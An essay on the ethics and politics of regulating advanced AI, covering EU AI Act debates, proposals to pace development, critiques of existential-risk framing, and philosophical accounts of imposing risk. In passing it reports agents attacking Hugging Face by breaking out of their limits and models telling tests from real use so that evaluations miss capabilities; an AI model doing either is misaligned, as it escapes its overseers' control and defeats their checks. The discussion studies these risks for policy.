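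At about the same time, OpenAI's leaders came closer to a permission rule by proposing that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal left open who would enforce this.

A permission rule enforces a duty not to harm in the way a driving licence does, by setting a condition on an activity that endangers others. It also holds back developers whose models would have hurt nobody, which is hard to defend unless training a model of unknown danger is itself an unjustified risk to others. The fixed waiting period needs a stronger justification, because it delays even a model that its developer has shown to be safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligence".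 That ban also needs a stronger justification, unless no such system could ever be safe enough.

#### An agreed pace

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to slow down now. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. Under a literal reading, developers would not have to do anything until governments have built the tools and decided to use them.

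The signatories are turning to a government because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 3 and racing each other at 2. A company that races alone gets 4, and the one left behind gets 1. Each does better by racing, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Companies can still make short delays on their own. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, but such delays put a company at a disadvantage if rivals don't match them.

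A duty not to harm does not easily justify an agreed pace of development. A company with a safe model and a sound safety case may still have to wait, because the danger comes from the race as a whole. Each company arguably wrongs people by pushing its rivals to cut corners, much as each factory contributes to smog, but the rivals choose to cut those corners, and no single company's restraint would end the race. Slowing down together looks more like cooperating to protect everyone, which is a positive duty.

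The companies may not be free to arrange this among themselves either. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, warn that safety agreements can raise problems under antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. A government could instead set the pace by statute, and its best justification would probably be its own duty to protect people.

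## The view that long-run risks are the wrong test, or that the law already goes too far

Proposals for audits, permission rules and a slower pace assume that preventing catastrophes is one of the main things AI law should do. Some critics think it should instead deal with harms that people can already document, such as discrimination by hiring tools. Others think the AI Act already requires too much of companies. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, the first group complained of deregulation and the second that little had changed.

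### The case for dealing with present harms

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, made an early version of this case just after negotiators provisionally agreed on the Act. Its commentary *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) criticises longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be today's top priority. Policymakers normally discount future effects, counting them for less the later they occur. At a discount rate of 3% a year, €1 billion of damage a century from now counts as about €52 million today. According to CEPS, longtermists set the rate at zero, so the interests of a huge future population always prevail. The commentary argues that this leaves no room for other goals, such as education, or for the ways AI might reduce other threats, for instance by monitoring infectious diseases. It praises the Act for regulating uses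 of AI that affect people now.

The point about discounting matters only if the danger is far away. The same damage in ten years would count as about €744 million. CEPS also treats discounting as a way to allow for the chance that the harm never happens, but someone who counts future lives in full can still multiply them by the probability of the harm.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decision-making, takes a more moderate position. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical AI with general cognitive abilities, as the sole focus. They object to treating AGI as inevitable, because people who do so debate how to make it safe instead of whether to build it. They also distrust estimates of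 the probability of human extinction, because these come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened rather than from repeated trials, such as coin tosses.

Such guesses can still dominate a calculation, because once possible future people count, even a tiny chance of extinction matters more than almost anything a law on hiring tools could achieve. Loi and colleagues answer that benefits elsewhere may be unable to outweigh the violation of a basic right, which is close to the constraint against doing harm.

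Their objection counts against a method of calculation more than against rules on dangerous models. Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough to guard against it unless the chance is minute. Nobody knows how small the chance is, so the complaint about false precision remains. After looking at job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025, Loi and colleagues said it was appropriate for the companies to prioritise testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but criticised the resources going to more speculative scenarios.

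#### Existential risk as an industry strategy

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), by AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, compares AI companies with the cigarette companies whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to future dangers, which makes present harms look small and makes their companies seem like the only ones able to control the technology.

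His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and soon after she praised voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

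This is suggestive, but it doesn't document a plan, and Kayser-Bril offers the motive as a guess. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed such warnings. If the warnings were meant to escape regulation, they didn't work very well, because the Act includes a separate set of duties for the most capable models. A company's motive for mentioning a danger is also weak evidence of whether the danger exists.

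### What academic papers on existential risk assume

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined the academic case for existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases of scholarly publications in September 2024 and found 233 items, which they cut to 81 by removing duplicates and papers that didn't meet their criteria. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81.

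Bareis and colleagues found that many papers moved quickly from existing AI to AGI without defining AGI well, and that a considerable share relied on claims that machines would become conscious or self-aware. Almost none discussed what such an AI would need, such as chips, investment and a favourable political climate. Probability estimates were common and varied enormously. One paper suggested that a particular type of AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%, while another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses look objective. They conclude that these scenarios are closer to "wishful worries", a term for problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

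The review gives good reason to distrust many of these papers, but their conclusions could still be true even if their arguments are bad. It also covers only peer-reviewed work in the two databases, although it acknowledges that much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and commentaries. Its coverage ends in September 2024, before most of the recent evidence on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

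Bareis and colleagues point to a few exceptions. They include Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal on negative rights because it starts with what people need protection from and doesn't depend on defining AI or predicting AGI. So a law of that kind might satisfy some critics of existential-risk research as well as people who worry about catastrophe.

### How likely the long-run risks are

Part of this dispute is factual. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

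Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. Evidence for risks from future capabilities rests more on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. They say that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. They also say that the likelihood, nature and timing of this risk remain uncertain. Researchers also find it hard to say what capabilities would make the risk high enough to justify mandatory safeguards.

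Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Economists are similarly divided over jobs. Those who expect AI to surpass people at nearly all tasks think wages and employment could fall significantly, while others expect modest effects. People with the same moral views could therefore disagree about long-run risks only because they expect AI to have different capabilities.

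Critics can cite the report's finding that current systems can't cause a loss of control. Their opponents can cite its finding that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so tests may miss dangerous capabilities. They can also cite its finding that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report's evidence predates December 2025, so it doesn't cover incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack was far from a lasting loss of control, but it makes it harder to dismiss AI that breaks out of its limits as science fiction.

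A duty not to harm also applies to unproven harms. A manufacturer that has never tested a new insecticide cannot defend selling it by pointing out that nobody has shown it to be poisonous. The case for regulating hiring tools in advance depends on the same idea. Ebers noted that the Commission had little solid evidence of harm when it proposed the Act, so a law limited to proven harms would probably leave out some of the high-risk uses that present-harms critics want it to cover. But regulators must still require some minimum of evidence, since anyone can imagine almost any product leading to disaster.

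### Whether one concern takes attention from the other

The other part of the dispute is about priority. Someone might accept that the long-run risks are real and still want less talk about them, because politicians have limited time and funders have limited money. This argument works only if attention to long-run risks reduces attention to present harms.

The evidence on individuals points against the claim that attention to existential risk distracts from current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, describes a study in which Hoes and Gilardi exposed participants to stories about existential risk. The participants became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise found the claim largely unsupported.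 It notes, for example, that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems during the debate about existential risk.

Institutions may behave differently from individuals. The review of human-like AI also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Loi and colleagues note that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research. That is a lot of money, but whether work on documented harms lost any depends on what the foundation would otherwise have funded.

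The *International AI Safety Report* itself is a clearer example. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks from the most capable AI. Bengio and colleagues say they want the report to complement other assessments, such as one by a United Nations panel. If the panel covers those subjects well, little is lost overall, but governments that read only the safety report will learn less about them.

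EU lawmakers postponed the duties on hiring tools and other high-risk systems, while the duties on the most capable models took effect. Businesses wanted lighter rules, and late technical standards gave the EU a reason for delay. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports an analysis by two groups that monitor lobbying, which found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Neither the lobbying nor the late standards had much to do with fear of extinction, so the delay is weak evidence that concern about long-run risks displaces attention to present harms. The same amendments added two bans on sexual imagery, which is a present harm. Enforcement budgets also overlap less than one might expect, because national authorities supervise most high-risk systems and the AI Office supervises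 general-purpose models.

The two concerns can support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues describe a possible route in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and countries then cannot deal with a catastrophic threat. If this is right, the rules on hiring and policing might also improve long-run safety, though nobody has measured by how much.

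### The complaint that the Act overregulates

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the EU mostly moved deadlines, although the problems lie in how the Act works.

Article 40 lets a provider show compliance by following official European standards, which is simpler than proving separately that it meets each requirement. But the standard-setting bodies haven't finished writing them. The standards are also meant to apply across fields as different as health care, education and policing, and Raposo expects that one that works in one field may be almost meaningless in another.

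An AI system in a medical device may also need two outside assessments, one under the AI Act and one under the rules for devices. The amendments let a single body carry out a combined assessment. This should save work, but only if enough bodies are qualified in both sets of rules, and such bodies are scarce. National governments contributed to the shortage. Euronews (2025) quoted the head of an association of testing companies, who said that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities in charge, and that assessment bodies could not receive official status until the states had named them.

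Raposo is also disappointed by "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new AI under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it is still liable for any harm and gets no tax relief or similar reward. The amendments create an EU-wide sandbox with priority for smaller companies. She thinks this is a real improvement in principle, but it is still unclear how the AI Office and data protection authorities will share supervision.

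Her objection to the computing threshold for systemic risk is weaker. She says that only a few leading developers can judge confidently whether a model crosses it, but they are also the developers most likely to train a model near it.

Raposo supports some regulation, and calls the new ban on intimate images a good rule because it identifies a specific problem and fixes it. But she argues that complicated rules protect rights badly because they favour companies with plenty of lawyers. The Good Lobby, a civil society group, similarly argues that the people most affected by AI may be least able to use a complicated law to challenge it. The amendments may have made this worse. Jean Monnet Saar, a site on European law, described the proposal for them as piecemeal and hard to interpret even for scholars who have studied the field for years.

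This criticism somewhat weakens the view that the Act enforces a duty not to harm. Such a duty cannot justify making a start-up spend €200,000 on an assessment that would have found nothing wrong even with a dangerous product. But an unclear rule should be made clearer, which need not weaken it. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, several European organisations argue that the Commission should have supported the Act with guidance, resources and timely standards, and that it used simplification to deregulate. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found the same split over the EU's wider programme of cutting digital rules, with industry calling it too slow and digital-rights groups saying it went too far.

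Simplifying a rule can also remove protection. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI should brake when someone steps in front of it but fails to recognise a worker. Nobody keeps a record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The amendments took machinery out of the high-risk rules that apply directly, and the Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the separate machinery law. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards, but Ståhl and Romani note that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

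Most of Raposo's complaints concern high-risk systems such as medical devices and hiring tools. Someone could accept all of them and still think the Act requires too little of the companies that build the most capable models.

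## Is imposing a risk a way of wronging someone?

The view that the AI Act enforces a duty not to harm is correct only if that duty also forbids imposing unjustified risks, including risks that never result in harm.

Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a case in which Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Adam is neither injured nor frightened, so philosophers call this a pure risk. Nearly everyone agrees that Beth acted wrongly. It is less clear that she wronged Adam, meaning that he in particular has a complaint against her. The negative-duty view of the Act depends on his having one.

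### Risks that come to nothing

On one view, Adam has no complaint because nothing happened to him. He is exactly as well off as if Beth had taken a taxi. Compensation law is mostly consistent with this view. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, quote several scholars who treat harm as a requirement for any claim in tort law, under which people sue over injuries. Adar and Perry themselves propose letting people sue over an unreasonable risk alone.

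This position is a poor guide to what people may do. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) describes an engineer who could reinforce a bridge before one very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. She does nothing and the bridge holds. If only the actual outcome matters, she did the right thing, but she could not have known that when she decided.

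A defender can reply that the engineer acted wrongly without wronging anyone in particular. The state could then still ban drunk driving and untested AI, but its justification would be its own duty to protect the public rather than anything Beth owed Adam, so the negative-duty view would no longer explain most of the Act.

Russian roulette makes this reply hard to accept. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the man never finds out. Smith points out that no amount of pleasure could justify this, that a bystander could use force to stop it, and that a state could punish it severely. These are the usual signs that one person has infringed another's rights. So the sleeper seems to have a complaint, and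 since he wasn't injured, it must be about something else.

### Risk as a harm in itself

Some philosophers answer that the sleeper was harmed. *Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein 2003) counts exposure to risk as a harm because it sets back a person's interests. Similarly, one might think that stealing a lottery ticket leaves its owner worse off even if the ticket would not have won.

The main difficulty with treating risk as a further harm is double counting. Suppose one person faces a 50% chance of an electric shock, another faces a 25% chance of the same shock, and both receive it. If risk were a further harm, the first person would have suffered more harm overall, yet the two seem equally badly off. Finkelstein answers that the actual loss absorbs the harm of the risk. This avoids double counting, but risk would then be an unusual kind of harm, because it would disappear when a worse harm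 occurred.

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk can wrong people by reducing their freedom. Someone who lays traps on common land closes off some of its paths, even to a walker who never takes those paths or learns about the traps. Imposing a risk narrows people's options in a similar way, and people need a range of worthwhile options to run their own lives. Oberdiek accepts that some risks are too remote to count, since a trap in a distant forest takes nothing away from someone who lives and works in a city.

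A review on the legal site Jotwell (2013) objects that risk "limits" options only metaphorically. It compares a gun aimed at a man in a chair with a device that will kill him if he moves. The device removes every option except sitting still, so on Oberdiek's account it should be the more serious wrong. But the review argues that the gun seems worse if the man plans to stay in his chair anyway and the gunman plans to shoot. The account also has trouble with babies, because they have no plans to disrupt, yet playing Russian roulette on a baby is surely no better than playing it on an adult.

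Anyone who says that imposing a risk wrongs people also has to say what sort of probability counts. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, three physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes this as the closest precedent for gambling with everyone's life. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so in one sense there was never any risk. But the people in charge were still gambling, given the evidence they had at the time.

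For AI, probability has to mean how likely the evidence makes an outcome, because there are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Adler (2003) goes further in *Risk, Death and Harm*, arguing that risk in the sense of a frequency is not a harm at all and that regulators should stop relying on it. If risk depends on the evidence, a developer can wrong people by releasing an untested model, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

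### A right not to be put at risk

People might have a right not to be put at risk even if risk is not a harm. But almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Making toast, for example, has a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Steigleder notes in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right against risk would have entirely implausible consequences in a society built on technology.

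#### Setting a threshold

It is hard to justify the obvious fix, which is to give people a right only against risks above some threshold. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights itself violates them. As Hansson reports, Nozick thought that believers in natural rights could not adopt a threshold, because they hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If they set no minimum for harms that are certain to happen, it would be odd to set one for probabilities. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* adds that nobody has proposed a credible way of deriving a threshold, and that one which ignores the benefits of an activity would be implausible anyway.

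Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed rights against risk in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) reports that she rejected a right against all risk imposition, and tentatively reads her as thinking that a theory of rights doesn't have to explain risk at all. On that reading, a threshold may still be a sensible rule for a legislature to adopt, but crossing it would not by itself violate anyone's rights.

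Smith sets out two further problems with a threshold. Suppose it is 1 in 500,000. Someone could put one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, pick a revolver at random and fire it at a sleeping neighbour. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but firing the revolver is still morally very different from making toast. The second problem arises when a risk is spread over many people. Suppose a man can dump a chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then have a 1-in-1,000 chance of injury, or in a river with a million people downstream, who would each have a 1-in-a-million chance. If only the first risk is above the threshold, the threshold view implies that he should choose the river. But if the risks are independent, the chance that he injures at least one person there is about 63%.

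#### A right that benefits can override

McCarthy accepts that people have a right not to be exposed to any risk, however small, but denies that this right is absolute. He borrows an example from Thomson in which someone takes a neighbour's medicine without permission because she will otherwise die. She may take it, but she owes the neighbour compensation, which suggests that she permissibly infringed the neighbour's right. On this view, the good an action does must sufficiently outweigh the burden on each person exposed, and the burden is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Very little good is enough to justify a Sunday drive, but no ordinary activity does enough good to justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

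This avoids a threshold, but it makes rights seem weak if a wish for toast can override them. It also makes it hard to distinguish the drive from a game of Russian roulette with a million chambers that gives the same pleasure and imposes the same risk. McCarthy suggests that the player intends the risk while the driver only foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays roulette on his neighbour because a third party has promised him toast if he does. The man wants only the toast, but his act is hardly any better than that of someone who plays for pleasure.

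Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends McCarthy's related idea that people should be liable for the risks they impose. This idea is attractive for catastrophes that would leave no claimants, because a developer could owe money for the risk while there was still someone to receive it.

#### Harm that needs no special explanation

Smith's own solution is to measure risk in a second way, by whether harm would be a normal outcome of an action, meaning one that needs no special explanation. However many revolvers there are, the bullet has to be somewhere, so a death would need no special explanation. A fatal toaster fire would need one, such as faulty wiring and an owner who had fallen asleep. On this view, people have a right that others not act in ways where harming them would be a normal outcome.

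This suggests a reason for testing and safeguards that doesn't depend on estimating probabilities. If a company released an untested model that it could not control, a disaster might need no more explanation than the bullet does. If the model had passed good tests and had several independent safeguards, a disaster would need an explanation of how they all failed.

#### A fair practice that benefits everyone exposed

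Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, since most people both impose its risks and benefit from it. A factory does not meet it if its neighbours breathe the fumes while other people receive the profits, however large.

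Much depends on what counts as the system. A developer might say the system is technological progress, which has benefited almost everybody. A critic might say it is the race to build the most capable models, whose gains go first to a few companies and their customers. Hansson observes that how decisions are grouped can affect the result, since workers may get a different level of protection against radiation depending on whether a regulator groups their exposure with other radiation questions or with other workplace hazards.

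### Three cases in numbers

The positions have different implications when the risk falls on everyone. The figures in these cases are illustrative, not estimates of the risk from any real system.

**Separate deaths.** If an AI system used worldwide gives each of 8 billion people an independent 1-in-10-million chance of dying this year, the expected number of deaths is 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 800. The actual number would almost certainly be between 700 and 900.

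In the one-event case, a model has a 1-in-10-million chance of killing everyone this year. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as before, but either nobody dies or all 8 billion people do.

**Twenty developers.** Each of twenty companies imposes a 0.1% chance per year of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2% a year. Each person's risk is about 200,000 times what it was in the other cases, and the expected deaths are almost 160 million. Over ten years, the chance of catastrophe would be about 18%. If all the companies relied on the same safety method and could only fail together, the combined risk would be 0.1% a year.

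| Position | Separate deaths | One event | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only actual harm wrongs people | About 800 people wronged | Almost certainly nobody | Probably nobody in a given year |
| Risk sets back an interest (Finkelstein) | Everyone, very slightly | Everyone, very slightly | Everyone, far more seriously |
| Risk narrows freedom (Oberdiek) | Perhaps only those who die | Probably nobody unless it happens | Plausibly everyone |
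| Right against risks above 1 in a million | Only those who die | Nobody unless it happens | Everyone, by each company |
| Right that benefits can override (McCarthy) | Permissible with modest benefits | The same | Each company needs about 10,000 times the justification |
| Right against normal harm (Smith) | Depends on whether a death would need explaining | Depends on whether the event would | Twenty companies no worse than one |
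| Right to a fair practice (Hansson) | Depends on who benefits | Depends on who benefits | Hard to satisfy for people who gain little |

Most of these views treat the first two cases alike because they are concerned with the risk to each person, but it isn't obvious that they should. Hansson defends using expected deaths to guide decisions about something like seat belts, where accidents are so numerous that chance evens out. A regulator who permitted a hundred risks of the first kind would see about 80,000 deaths, while one who permitted a hundred of the second kind would see either no deaths or the death of everyone, which no later decisions could make up for. Häggström thinks expected deaths deserve serious weight but are not decisive, because decision theorists still dispute whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

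The entry for Smith in the last column shows a weakness of his measure. If a catastrophe at any one of the twenty companies would be abnormal, a catastrophe somewhere among them would be just as abnormal, because abnormality doesn't add up across companies as probability does. Smith allows that people might also have a right against high probabilities, and a law on AI would need both measures.

### Per person, per developer or in total

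A legislature can limit the risk to each person or the total number of expected deaths. A limit of 1 in a million per person would permit all 800 of the separate deaths each year. A limit on expected deaths would count them, but could be unfair to individuals. Hansson describes a gas leak at a factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so a manager who considers only the total would send him. Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to do so, out of fairness to the repairman. So for ordinary AI systems, there is a case for limiting both the risk to each person and the total.

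The conflict disappears for an event that kills everyone, because each person's risk is then the probability of the event. The remaining question is whether to limit each developer's risk or their combined risk. Hansson reports that the usual limits of concern for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals for limits above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. The twenty companies' risks are far above all of these. If each company instead imposed a risk of 1 in 200,000, half the more lenient usual limit, none would exceed that limit. Together, however, they would impose a risk of about 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit.

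If people have a right only against risks above a threshold, and each developer's risk counts separately, then developers who each stay below the threshold violate no one's rights. On McCarthy's view, each developer infringes everyone's rights to some degree and must justify its own share of the risk, whatever the others do. That seems closer to the truth, since even a 1-in-200,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 40,000 expected deaths, which makes a developer's share far more serious than one harmless drop added to a polluted river.

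Even so, someone has to limit the total risk. If a legislature capped it at 1 in 10,000 and divided it equally among twenty developers, each would get 1 in 200,000. A twenty-first would reduce every share to 1 in 210,000. It would be strange if a company's natural duty to others became stricter because a stranger had founded a competitor, but fishing quotas ordinarily shrink when another boat joins. Setting the cap therefore seems to be part of the state's duty to protect people. Once the state has divided the total fairly, a company that exceeds its share breaks a negative duty.

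So a law based on the duty not to harm should require each developer to justify the risk it imposes, and the state should also limit the total risk. The Act's rules on residual risk and systemic risk partly meet the first requirement. They don't limit the total, and nobody could apply such a limit precisely while the probabilities are so uncertain.

### Consent and benefit as defences

Häggström, a mathematician, begins his essay with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has started to lift. The driver asks the passenger, who is travelling with his two closest relatives, whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger obviously says no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman had even more reason for restraint, because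 nobody knew the probability, the possible loss was far greater, and Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives were at stake.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no such catastrophe followed. That does not show whether the release was permissible, just as the bridge holding does not show that the engineer was right. Häggström's comparison depends on his judgment that the risk from continued AI development is well above 10%, and many experts reject that estimate.

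#### Whether people have consented

A developer's customers may have consented to some risks by accepting its terms of service, but nobody else has. Häggström nevertheless doubts that the medical idea of informed consent applies here, because requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto over any large project. Hansson makes the same point about everyday activities. If one man could forbid his neighbour to drive, and the neighbour could forbid him to heat his house with coal, the result would be a "society of stalemates".

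Häggström would settle for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk was a leading issue. He thought neither condition held when he wrote. Such consent would strengthen a developer's case, but it has limits. A village may vote on how much smoke each chimney can emit, and bind households that voted against the rule, but it may not vote to let someone poison one household. An American election also cannot give consent on behalf of people in Bangladesh, who would bear the same risk of extinction and had no vote.

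#### Whether the benefits justify the risk

The benefits of AI are far larger than five minutes saved in a taxi, but on many of the views above, it also matters who receives them. On Hansson's view, a developer must show that the people exposed to the risk gain from it. Cheaper software for a bank doesn't benefit a farmer who never uses it, though a new malaria vaccine might.

The best argument from benefit is that AI could make everyone safer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might help. He calls the highest chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Suppose other dangers carry a 5% chance of extinction this century, and advanced AI would cut this to 2% while adding a 2% risk of its own. The total would fall from 5% to about 4%. Each person would be safer with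 AI than without it, and it's hard to see what complaint anyone could have.

This is a serious defence even for people who believe in moral constraints, since many of them make exceptions to avert a disaster. But it needs evidence that AI would reduce the other dangers by more than the danger it adds, and that slower or safer development would not bring most of the same benefit. Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who must convincingly show before release that the risk is small. That seems right, since they are asking to impose the risk and know most about their models.

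Aaronson's 2% figure also applies to AI development as a whole, not to each new model, because if each model carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, 35 models would raise the total risk above 50%.

### Whether it matters that a rival would build it anyway

Developers often argue that stopping would achieve nothing because a competitor would build the same system. Häggström lists this among the likely reasons companies continue despite knowing the risks, and says that explaining behaviour does not excuse it. But the defence has some support in the ordinary definition of harm as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

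Suppose Ann poisons the village well, knowing that Bob would otherwise have done it an hour later. The villagers would have died either way, so by that definition Ann has not harmed them. If Bob had acted first, he could have said the same about Ann. The definition therefore implies that nobody harmed the villagers, whoever poisoned the well. That is absurd, so the definition is wrong. Ann has a duty not to poison people, even if Bob would do it otherwise.

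The defence is often factually wrong as well. If one of the twenty developers stopped and the others carried on as before, the yearly chance of catastrophe would fall from about 1.98% to 1.88%, or almost 8 million fewer expected deaths. The developer would have to show that its rivals would take enough extra risks to cancel this out, not just that they would stay in business.

A better version of the defence is that a careful company should build the system before a careless one does. Suppose the careful company would impose a 0.1% risk and the careless one 1%. If the careful company keeps the other out of the market, everyone's risk falls from 1% to 0.1%. Nobody would have reason to prefer the larger risk, so this could justify the careful company's conduct even to someone who takes the duty not to harm seriously. But if both companies go ahead, the total risk rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

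Häggström's history of the industry suggests that new companies have mostly added to the number of competitors. On his account, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company may have sincerely meant to be safer, and may have developed safeguards that others copied, but none of them removed the rival it was worried about.

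A company is hard to believe when it says it would stop if the others did, but then opposes a rule that would make them all stop.

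## Can a duty not to harm be owed to people not yet born?

If an AI developer risks killing everyone, that risk falls on the 8 billion people who already exist, but some long-run risks would fall mostly on people who don't exist yet. Suppose someone buries a drum of poison above a village well, and the drum will take 120 years to leak. No one who will drink the poison has been born yet, but burying the drum still seems wrong. It is harder to say what is wrong with an act that endangers later people when the act also determines which people will exist.

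### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of this difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived at another time would have had a different child. In *The Paralysis Argument* (2019), MacAskill and Mogensen point out that a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg.

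Suppose a government decides in 2030 to let ministries, banks and power companies hand their main decisions to AI systems that nobody will be able to correct later. Offices close in some cities and open in others, so people move and meet partners they would not otherwise have met. Mara is born in 2080 to a family that began when her grandparents both moved to a town with a new data centre. She is healthy and glad to be alive, but neither she nor anyone else has a say in how her country is run. If the government had decided against the change, her grandparents would not have met and Mara would not exist.

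The decision therefore didn't make Mara worse off than she would otherwise have been. Suppose that a million people would be born in the country in 2080 whatever the government decided, and that we could score their lives from 0 to 100. The average would be 80 if the government refused and 50 if it agreed, but different people would be born in each case. The second outcome looks much worse, but it isn't worse for anyone born in it. On the ordinary definition of harm, the government harmed none of them by agreeing.

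That definition already fails when Ann poisons a well that Bob would otherwise have poisoned. We can repair it for that case by comparing the villagers' fate with what would have happened if nobody had poisoned the well. But the repair doesn't show that Mara was harmed, because she would never have been born if her country had stayed under human control.

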